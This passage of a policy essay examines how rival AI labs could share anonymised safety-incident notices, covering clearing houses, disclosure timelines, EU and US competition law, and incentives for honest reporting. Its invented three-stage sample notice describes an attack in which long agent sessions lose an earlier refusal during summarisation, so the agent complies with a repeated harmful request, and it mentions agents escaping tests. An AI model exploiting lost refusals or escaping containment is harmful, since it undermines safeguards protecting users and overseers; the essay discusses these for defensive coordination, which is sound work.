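1. The lab sends it under its own name, over a line that proves who is writing.
2. The staff check that it makes sense and compare it with earlier notices about the same flaw.
3. They rewrite it in a standard form, removing the lab's name, its model's name and any test or phrase that would identify it.
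4. They send it to the labs whose systems may be affected.
5. They pass questions back to the sender without telling either side who the other is.

Rewriting the report matters most, because a lab that only deletes its name will leave other clues to its identity. The staff who rewrite it need to understand the subject well enough to change the wording without changing the meaning.

For the fourth step, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests labels that recipients subscribe to, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Between rivals, the labels should describe a type of system, such as agents that browse the web, because a model's name reveals its maker.

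The 2024 proposal estimated that a clearing house would cost about $8 million a year, with a staff of 15 handling between 100 and 1,000 capability reports, most of them from five to ten companies. It recommended a government office or, as a second choice, an independent body like the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates warnings about software flaws. An independent body could start without a new law and might hire more easily.

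Notifying a government is useful because it can protect a power grid or warn another country. But labs may worry about what else officials will do with the information. The proposal would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and tell officials not to collect information about how a lab achieved a capability. Kolt and colleagues would give trustworthy agencies the sender's name even when rivals receive an anonymous version. This is sensible because an official dealing with an emergency needs to know whom to call.

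Labs' current promises to governments are weaker. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind may share a model's relevant characteristics, its test results and the plans for reducing the risk if the model poses a serious unresolved danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework half marks for sharing information because the promise relies on words like "may" and "aim to".

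In a channel between Washington and Beijing, each government could act as the clearing house for its own labs. If the messages kept to technical facts, as Elmgren and Koh propose, the recipient would not need to know which company was involved, unless that company's systems were still causing harm.

A clearing house also collects the flaws that attackers most want to know about. *FLARE-AI*, a reporting tool as well as a survey, avoids this by storing nothing unless the user opts in. The user creates a report and picks who receives it. However, without a central body, nobody removes names or notices that three labs have reported the same problem. *AI Security Priorities* recommends treating the sharing system as a high-value target. A partial safeguard is to delete the link between a notice and its sender once follow-up questions have ended.

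Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

### Limits on use, and delay

The parties can also restrict what a recipient does with a notice. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that indicate how widely a reader may share a message. The 2024 proposal would add contracts that limit how recipients use the information, forbid them to pass it to the sender's competitors and require an immediate alert if it leaks. An agreement among rivals would have to change the ban on sharing with competitors, since the recipients are competitors, but it could still restrict the notice to named safety and security staff.

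These limits work better for attachments, such as a set of test prompts, than for news of a capability, because engineers will still know the capability is possible after their company deletes the files.

Delaying a notice can hide when a lab made its discovery. If a notice appears in the week a lab finishes testing a new model, rivals may guess that a release is near. A clearing house could hold routine notices and send them together once a month. Delay is a bad choice for urgent flaws, though, and *AI Security Priorities* favors speed over completeness because a flaw found today may no longer matter in a few months. It is better to send a bare warning at once and the details later.

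### What software companies do

Software security has a well-tested version of this approach, called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends the software's maker a detailed technical description of the flaw and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If users receive the fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the report 30 days after the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). Otherwise, it publishes the report at the deadline.

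In July 2025 the team added an earlier step: it would tell the public that it had found a flaw within about a week of telling the maker (Willis, 2025). Willis's reason was that a flaw in a component remains dangerous until the companies that use the component in their products have passed the fix on to their users, and an early alert gives those companies time to prepare. Companies that build on a lab's model are in much the same position.

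These alerts contain very little. An entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, updated in November 2026, gives only a reference number, the affected product (Apple's macOS Frameworks), the date the team reported the flaw (30 October) and the deadline (28 January 2027). The team leaves out technical details, working attack code and anything else that would substantially help someone find the flaw, as The Record reported when the policy began.

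AI labs could copy the stages but would have to change some of the rules. Project Zero names the product, but a notice between rivals should name only a class of system. Several labs may also have the same flaw, so publishing it once the first lab has a fix would expose the others. The 90 days should start on the same date for every recipient, and early publication should wait until all of them have a fix. It is also harder to tell when a model is fixed, because a new safeguard may only make an attack succeed less often. The parties would have to agree on how rarely an attack must succeed for the model to count as fixed.

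### When a notice teaches misuse

Besides giving away secrets to competitors, a notice can teach someone how to cause harm. This danger is greater for AI than for most software. Turning the description of a software flaw into an attack usually takes some skill, but a jailbreak can be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

European law now has detailed rules on this problem. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report flaws that attackers are already using to a national response team, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), it may hold back all or part of a report if sharing it would do more harm than good, handling labels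 would not be enough, and at least one of these conditions applies:

- the maker expects to have a fix or user guidance within 72 hours;
- the report alone would let someone create an attack;
- the other teams can protect people with only part of the report;
- the team is acting as a trusted go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

The first condition applies for only 72 hours. If the fix hasn't arrived by then, the team must send the report, so a company can't postpone a warning indefinitely by promising a repair. A team may also withhold a report from a counterpart that has been hacked, or stop using the shared reporting platform if attackers have got into it. A clearing house for AI labs would need both of these rules.

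The same regulation describes about the smallest useful notice. In the most sensitive cases, the EU's cybersecurity agency learns only that a maker has filed a report, the type of product, the general nature of the attack, and that the maker has cited security grounds for withholding the rest. The agency cannot fix the problem with this information, but it can prepare.

The working example is usually the dangerous part of an AI notice, but a lab can often replace it with a harmless one. For example, recipients could tell their own model to refuse all questions about an invented substance, then test whether the reported technique makes it answer anyway. This removes the hazardous content but still reveals the technique. If the technique is too simple to describe safely, the clearing house could run the test itself on each recipient's model and report only the result. The clearing house would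 then know every lab's weak points, which makes its own security even more important.

Some evidence should never be attached to a notice. Longpre and colleagues point out that if a model produces sexual images of children, possessing those images as proof may be a crime. Few of the systems they studied give guidance about this. A developer can state in the notice that the safeguard failed and leave the images to the authorities that handle such material.

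Secrecy can also slow other labs' defenses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) argues that one developer's discovery should promptly inform safeguards at other labs. Once a technique is circulating on social media, withholding it from those labs mainly keeps it from the people who could defend against it.

### A sample notice in three stages

European product makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and, for a flaw that attackers are using, a final report within 14 days of a fix. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells them not to delay the early warning for a deep technical analysis. Draft rules that China published in December 2023 would have set a shorter deadline, requiring companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, according to *AI incident reporting*.

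Stages largely meet the Frontier Model Forum's objection to hasty deadlines, because the first message needs to contain only what the lab already knows.

The European Commission also published a template on 4 November 2025 for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that European reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, among other things. A notice to a rival needs much less detail, but it could borrow the Commission's statement that reporting an incident does not admit wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice, and an agreement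 among labs could not bind a court either.

The failure in this sample is invented. When an AI agent works on one task for hours, its software replaces the early part of the record with a summary to save space. At one lab, an agent refuses a harmful request, but the summary leaves out the refusal. When the user asks again, the agent complies. Other labs' agents use similar summaries. The lab catches a customer exploiting the failure and its staff reproduce it, which starts the time limit for notifying rivals.

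Within one hour, the clearing house sends this:

> Notice 14, stage 1, is for named safety and security staff only. In sessions lasting several hours, agents carry out requests that they should refuse. Short conversations appear safe. The severity is high. At least one outside user knows how to cause the failure, but the method does not appear to be public. As an interim step, developers can limit the length of agent sessions or have a person review the long ones. We have withheld the cause, the method, the test, and our name and model.

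This message is crude, and acting on it will inconvenience some customers, but a recipient can do so immediately. It does not contain enough detail for a reader to reproduce the attack easily.

After one day, the recipients get the cause and a way to check for it:

In stage 2 of Notice 14, the sender tells the same readers that a summary of the session can omit an earlier refusal, which leads the model to treat a repeated request as new. To check for this failure, readers can tell an agent to refuse questions about an invented substance, ask about the substance, continue until the software has made a summary, and ask again. As an interim fix, they can keep a list of refusals outside the summary and show it to the model after each summary. The sender leaves the severity rating unchanged and reports that the failure is common in its tests. It withholds the customer's wording, the exact failure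 rate, how its software writes summaries, and its own name and model.

A skilled reader could now work out an attack, so the notice still goes only to named staff. The risk is acceptable because the notice includes a fix that engineers can install without retraining a model. Without a fix, the clearing house should withhold the cause and repeat the advice to limit sessions.

The final stage follows after two weeks:

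> This is stage 3 of Notice 14, and its readers remain the same until publication. At least three developers' agents had this flaw. Keeping refusals outside the summary prevented nearly all failures in tests by the sender and two recipients. The lasting fix is to test safeguards after each summary as well as at the start of a session. The clearing house will publish the cause and the fix 90 days after stage 1, or 30 days after every recipient has a fix, whichever comes first. This notice is not an admission of wrongdoing by any developer. The sender has withheld the customer's wording and identity, all developers' and models' names, architecture, training data, computing power and release plans.

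The published version leaves out the names too, although a developer may choose to identify itself. No version ever includes the customer's wording, because a lab that has the fix and the harmless test doesn't need it.

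## Keeping the agreement within competition law

The invented Notice 14 advises labs to limit the length of their agents' sessions until the labs have a fix. Competition law lets each lab decide on its own to follow that advice, but restricts what it may agree with its rivals. If the labs promised each other to shorten sessions until a certain date, they would be agreeing to sell a worse product, and their American customers might be able to sue them for it.

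### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. Customers who win a private suit receive three times their losses, and each company that took part can be liable for the whole amount. A small lab could therefore owe money for losses suffered by a much larger lab's customers.

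Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that delays a model because a test alarmed its engineers has not broken the law, even if other labs then delay theirs for their own reasons. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, uses OpenAI's charter to show how one company's promise could turn into an agreement. The charter commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. Felstead thinks carrying out the clause might therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

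Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under this rule, the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies may then show that the agreement helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

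Courts would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to an agreement to exchange accident reports. They might not apply it to an agreement to hold back new models, because limiting output is a long-established way to raise prices.

### How courts treat exchanges of information

Companies can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. The Supreme Court's 1969 Container Corporation decision concerned makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States. When one maker asked, another would reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and would expect the same in return. The makers had not agreed on what to charge, but the Court still found a violation because a few companies dominated the market, their boxes were much alike, and the exchange kept prices close together.

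The Gypsum case of 1978 concerned wallboard makers who had telephoned each other to check prices. The Court explained that exchanging information is not illegal in itself and can make a market more competitive. The effect depends mainly on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged, and exchanging current prices poses the greatest risk to competition.

A federal appeals court went into more detail in Todd v. Exxon (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil companies had kept pay down by sharing salary data about their professional staff. Judge Sonia Sotomayor wrote the opinion that let the case go ahead. She considered how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. The companies had used an outside consultant to compile the data, but that did not get the case dismissed.

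The labs' position is weakened by the fact that only a few companies sell the most capable models and their products do similar things. But the kind of information they would share helps their case, because a rival that learns how an agent lost track of a refusal can repair its own agents but learns nothing about what to charge.

The age of the information is a less useful test here. Courts worry less about old prices because companies can't easily use them to coordinate new ones, but warnings have to be recent to be useful. The labs therefore have to limit the legal risk through what a notice covers. Leaving out the sender's name, its model and its release plans protects the sender's secrets and removes most of what would concern a court. Publishing the notice after 90 days also helps, because customers can then see what the labs told each other.

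The Todd case is also a warning about clearing houses. A clearing house lowers the legal risk if it removes competitively sensitive information, but one that passed on every lab's release dates would only make an illegal exchange more efficient.

### Warning rivals and slowing down with them

Suppose a lab's agents escape through a flaw in a widely used programming tool. The lab could tell its rivals what the flaw is and how to fix it. It could also say that it has delayed its next model until March and hopes they will wait too. That wouldn't help them fix the flaw. The lab would be letting its rivals know that they can take their time, and inviting them to agree on a delay.

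The first message is usually defensible, because every lab that receives it can make a better product and remains free to decide when to sell it. The second is an offer to restrain output, which Felstead treats as the hard case. In the coordinated pause he describes, a lab would notify its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had dealt with the risk. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as the kind of restraint the Sherman Act was written to prevent. The notice in his scheme is much like those in an incident agreement, and the legal danger comes from the accompanying promise to stop development.

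Good intentions are a weak defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients.

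The engineers also argued that lives were at stake, and the Court did not consider how many. A lab therefore might not succeed by arguing that a catastrophe caused by AI would be far worse than a badly designed bridge.

Safety still matters under these rulings. A court can accept that sharing accident reports lets every lab sell a more reliable agent, because customers want reliable agents and labs will still compete to provide them, but it should not accept that customers are better off if the labs compete less. Some specialists read the law more strictly. One anonymous contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, wrote that the engineers' case arguably stops agencies from offsetting any harm to competition with safety benefits. Even on that reading, an exchange of accident reports would be allowed if it didn't harm competition.

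Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid competing on it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint program on pollution controls. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing the devices, and to install them only on dates they set together. The companies settled that year. A clause that barred any lab from introducing a new safeguard until the others were ready would have the same fault and make AI more dangerous.

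Some parts of an otherwise ordinary incident agreement come close to the line:

- If a lab's decision to delay a release triggers an urgent notice, a rival that knows the trigger can infer the delay. The clearing house should therefore never reveal why a notice was due.
- A warning before a dangerous hacking test suggests that a new model is nearly ready. The warning can give the dates and a telephone number without mentioning the model, and it can go first to the companies that escaped agents might reach.
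- A clearing house may recommend a temporary fix. It should not ask the labs to confirm that they will all adopt it, because the answers would begin to look like an agreement.
- Holding back publication until every recipient has a fix is a restriction that all the parties accept. It is easier to defend because it keeps attackers from using the flaw and does not delay any product.

### Guidance that the agencies withdrew

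In April 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaborations among competitors. For more than twenty years, companies could consult them to see how the agencies would judge an agreement of this sort. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would not normally challenge. Joint research could qualify if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. An agreement that included nearly every frontier lab might have failed that test, but its lawyers would at least have known how the agencies reasoned.

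The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. In 2023 they had already withdrawn an older policy for health care, which described a safe way to exchange surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than a quarter of it. Lawyers in many other industries had also used these thresholds.

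In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations. In November, the most common view among the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts was still that the law needed no exemption for AI but that guidance would help.

Felstead argues that uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. He suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Either company could also have had commercial reasons for not showing a rival an unreleased model.

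### Legal tools that already exist

Labs do not have to wait for new guidelines. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Each existing tool protects against a different risk.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In October 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a service that let companies share reports of cyber incidents anonymously. TruSTAR was very similar to the clearing house that an AI agreement would need.

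A letter covers only the facts that the company disclosed. The department can change its position later, and a customer can still sue. Felstead calls this route more onerous than general guidance, which is true if every new form of cooperation needs its own letter. For a single agreement with a finished text, requesting one is probably the best first step. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the agencies should reply promptly.

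Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 because companies said that fear of lawsuits was holding back joint research. Courts judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. If its members notify the two agencies within 90 days of signing, they can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A defendant may also recover its legal fees from a plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit.

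The law's definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information, so it would fit a group that tests safeguards together better than one that only passes on warnings. The law doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, and it excludes exchanges about prices, costs, sales or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. Felstead wants Congress to amend it to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as the process is transparent and the limits are temporary and open to review.

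A 2004 amendment extended some of these protections to organizations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch might therefore qualify for those protections while its three founders did not.

**The 2014 statement on cybersecurity.** In an April 2014 policy statement, the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. The same reasoning applies well to notices about jailbreaks and escaped agents. However, the policy statement does not bind courts, and the agencies could withdraw it as they withdrew the guidelines.

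**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** is the only one of the four laws that creates a real exemption. Under the act, exchanging cyber threat indicators (such as the technical traces of an attack) or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". The act does not permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

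Traces left by an agent that breaks into another company's computers would fit this definition fairly well, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen would not. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant safety research, but would prefer an explicit exemption for AI.

The act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent agreement, because Congress made it temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. Felstead described it as in place in March 2026. The parties should check that the act is in force before relying on it, and write an agreement that would be lawful without it.

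The government also has a stronger but rarely used tool, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve companies' voluntary agreements that serve national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials must sponsor and supervise such an agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive one would not achieve its purpose. The labs don't need a tool this strong to exchange incident reports, but it could give them much of what they have asked for on slowing down, without a new law.

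| Tool | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A challenge by the Justice Department, as long as its view and the facts stay the same | Private suits |
| Cooperative research act | Per se treatment; triple damages, if the members notify the agencies | Suits for actual damages; any limit on output |
| 2014 statement | Little, beyond showing how the agencies reasoned | Private suits; a change of policy |
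| 2015 cybersecurity act | All federal antitrust claims over the information it covers | Biological and other non-cyber dangers; any period when the act has lapsed |
| Defense Production Act, Section 708 | Antitrust suits over conduct within the approved agreement | Anything outside the approved text |

### The labs' request for an exemption

The labs' dispute with the government in 2026 was mainly about slowing AI development, not exchanging reports. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.

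Amodei asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two statements are compatible if Altman meant safety testing and standards, and Amodei meant the pace of development. Neither the public nor a court can easily tell which conversations each of them meant.

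Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said that regulations would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that an exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

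The administration called the labs' bid "moat-digging", a moat being a business advantage that keeps competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the companies' request to Congress and regulators as one for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. A waiver limited to warnings about accidents would protect incumbents much less than permission to agree on how fast everyone may improve.

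Critics of big business were just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" but still offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Almost none of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption either. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a well-known example that came before the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with new members, who voted against approving a competing plastic product.

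It is reasonable to be suspicious of an agreed slowdown, since the companies with the best models would gain the most from locking in their lead. There is much less reason to be suspicious of incident notices, which would probably help newcomers most because they have seen the fewest accidents. Newcomers would lose that benefit if the leading labs kept the notices to themselves, so the agreement should admit any developer that meets published technical and security requirements.

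A compromise also appears possible. According to Felstead, Ferguson voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may be open to guidance even though he opposes an exemption. A short statement that the agencies will judge exchanges of AI incident reports under the rule of reason would give the labs most of the certainty they need to share those reports, though it would give them none about agreeing to a slowdown.

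Amodei's November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would include limits on how quickly AI may improve itself. If Congress set such limits, the labs could obey them without having to agree on anything among themselves. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their competitors, because the Supreme Court protects their right to petition the government.

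Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement from competition law. In 1940 oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that the government had known about their program, but the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not make it legal by tacitly approving it. A friendly remark from the White House about safety cooperation would not protect the labs either.

### Buist v. Anthropic

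On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that sells Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and ask for triple damages and an order stopping the slowdown (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

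The complaint alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei's essay is the alleged offer. The Associated Press reports that Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement on the same day. The plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's later confirmation that it was already working with Anthropic and Google.

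The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the labs knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows that they meant to do it anyway. Accepting this argument would punish companies for asking whether a plan is legal, which the business review procedure encourages them to do.

The weakest part of the subscribers' theory is the claim that the labs made an agreement. Executives can all say that slower progress would be wise without promising each other anything. Since its Twombly decision of 2007, the Supreme Court has required a complaint to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior alone is not enough. A 1939 precedent does help the subscribers. A theater chain sent several film distributors the same letter, which named them all as recipients, and the distributors then changed their contracts as it asked. The Court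 upheld the finding that they had conspired. Because those distributors had acted as well as communicated, the subscribers would need evidence that the labs slowed down together. They would also need a way to estimate the dollar value of the improvements they missed.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Under the engineers' case they don't have to, because a sincere agreement to restrain competition can still be illegal. They also say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption.

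The suit attacks an alleged slowdown, not the exchange of accident reports, so it gives no direct reason to abandon an incident agreement. But it does show how a court might view such an agreement. If the same executives discuss accidents and the pace of development in the same meetings, a plaintiff can present every notice as part of a plan to slow down. The labs should keep the two subjects in separate documents and meetings, preferably handled by different people. The agreement should also say that each party remains free to decide what to develop and when to release it. This makes an honest arrangement easier to defend, though it won't help a lab that behaves otherwise.

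### European law

The American labs also sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty applies. It covers formal agreements, decisions by trade associations, and coordination that falls short of an agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court ruled that a single meeting at which rivals exchange information can count as such coordination. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

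Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave real competition in place. Even if an exchange of anonymous warnings restricted competition, it could probably meet all four. A joint pause would have trouble meeting the last two.

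In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler on diesel cars. The three companies had discussed the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid and reached an understanding that none of them would clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission told the companies that some of their other technical cooperation was acceptable, including a common design for the opening through which drivers fill the tank. AI labs could likewise agree on a common format for notices or a minimum level of safety, but not on a maximum.

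### Sorting the clauses

The yearly review needs the most care, because people who know each other well will talk about more than the agenda. A competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend the meeting and keep minutes. If someone mentions a release date, the others should object, have the objection recorded and leave if the discussion continues.

The ratings below assume that most of the leading American labs have joined. They are based on decided cases, none of which concerned AI, so the labs should still ask the Justice Department about the final text.

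| Sample clause | Risk | Reason, and how to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep their agents out of systems they have no permission to enter | Low | Largely repeats existing law |
| Each developer has a contact who answers at any hour | Low | Reveals nothing about competition |
| A developer warns the victim once it traces an attack to its own agents | Low | Protects the victim and limits no product |
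| A clearing house passes on the type of failure, a test and a fix, without names or release plans | Low | Technical information that improves every lab's product |
| Recipients may use notices only for safety and security | Low | Limits the exchange to its purpose |
| Labs wait to publish a flaw until all recipients have a fix | Low to medium | Needs a fixed final date, such as 90 days |
| Labs send each other signed notices about unreleased models | Medium | Can reveal product plans; use a clearing house |
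| Labs warn each other before dangerous hacking tests | Medium | Can reveal that a release is near; leave out the model and its purpose |
| Labs test each other's unreleased models | Medium | Use separate staff or an outside tester, and notify the agencies under the cooperative research act |
| Labs adopt a common minimum safety standard | Medium | Can keep out smaller companies; let outsiders comment, and let every lab exceed the standard |
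| Labs hold a yearly review of accidents | Medium | Conversation can stray; have a lawyer present |
| Only the founding labs may join | Medium to high | Denies warnings to competitors; admit anyone who meets published requirements |
| Labs exchange planned release dates or training schedules | High | Helps rivals coordinate output; remove the clause |
| All labs stop developing a type of model when one fails a test | High | Restrains output; leave it to legislation or a government-approved agreement |
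| No lab introduces a safeguard before the others are ready | High | Ends competition on safety; remove the clause |
| Labs refuse to do business with developers that do not join | High | A group boycott; remove the clause |
| Labs agree to pass the cost of safeguards on to customers | High | Price fixing, which is illegal per se; remove the clause |

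## Getting rivals to report honestly, and checking that they do

Under the 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies mostly reported each other's misconduct, and each knew that the other had evidence. If one side broke the rules, the other could complain or break them too. An accident clause between AI labs would be harder to keep, because each lab would have to report its own failures to competitors who might otherwise never hear of them.

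### A game between two labs

A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. In each round, one of two labs, chosen by a fair coin flip, has an accident to report. Warning the other lab lowers the sender's payoff by c = 3, through embarrassment, legal risk and staff time, and raises the recipient's by b = 10, because the recipient avoids the same accident. Silence has no penalty unless the other lab finds out, which happens with probability q and ends cooperation for good.

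While both labs keep reporting, each pays 3 in half of the rounds and gains 10 in the other half, an average of (b − c)/2 = 3.5 a round. Future rounds count for less than the present one, partly because the arrangement might end for other reasons. If D is the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one, all its future cooperation is worth D/(1 − D) × 3.5. Silence saves the lab 3 now but risks losing that future with probability q, so the lab reports honestly if

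c ≤ q × D/(1 − D) × (b − c)/2

D must be at least 0.46 if the other lab always detects silence, and at least 0.90 if it detects silence one time in ten. If D is just the chance of another round, the lab has to expect about one more round in the first case and about nine in the second.

| Cost of reporting | Lowest D if silence is always detected | If detected half the time | If detected one time in ten |
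|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| c = 3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| c = 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Surface ships were close to the left-hand column. A lab whose model escapes a test but reaches nobody else is in the right-hand column or worse. Labs in a race may also have a low D, because a company that expects to win or go under within two years has few rounds left.

The agreement can make reporting less burdensome, make silence easier to detect, or add a penalty. Suppose D is 0.8 and q is 0.1. A lab that stays silent then saves 3 but risks losing 14, an expected loss of 1.4. The lab would report if it faced an extra penalty of 16 when caught, or if q rose to about 0.21.

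The game assumes that both labs have the same number of accidents. A lab that has three-quarters of them, perhaps because its models are the most advanced, gains an average of only 0.25 a round. It would need a D of at least 0.92 even if the other lab always detected its silence. The lab whose warnings the others need most may therefore have the weakest reason to send them, so the agreement has to offer it something besides other labs' notices, such as legal protection.

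Ending cooperation is also too severe a punishment to be realistic. It hurts the lab that ends it, and one mistaken accusation would destroy a useful arrangement. The navies complained about violations but kept meeting. If a lab hides an accident, the others could instead stop sending it routine notices for a few months, but this milder penalty would need a higher chance of detection to deter as well.

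### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

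The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting program in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which had researchers studying human error and no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

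The FAA still gives people a reason to report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it may find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or license suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

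Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip of paper with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. By 2018 it had received more than a million reports without revealing anyone's identity.

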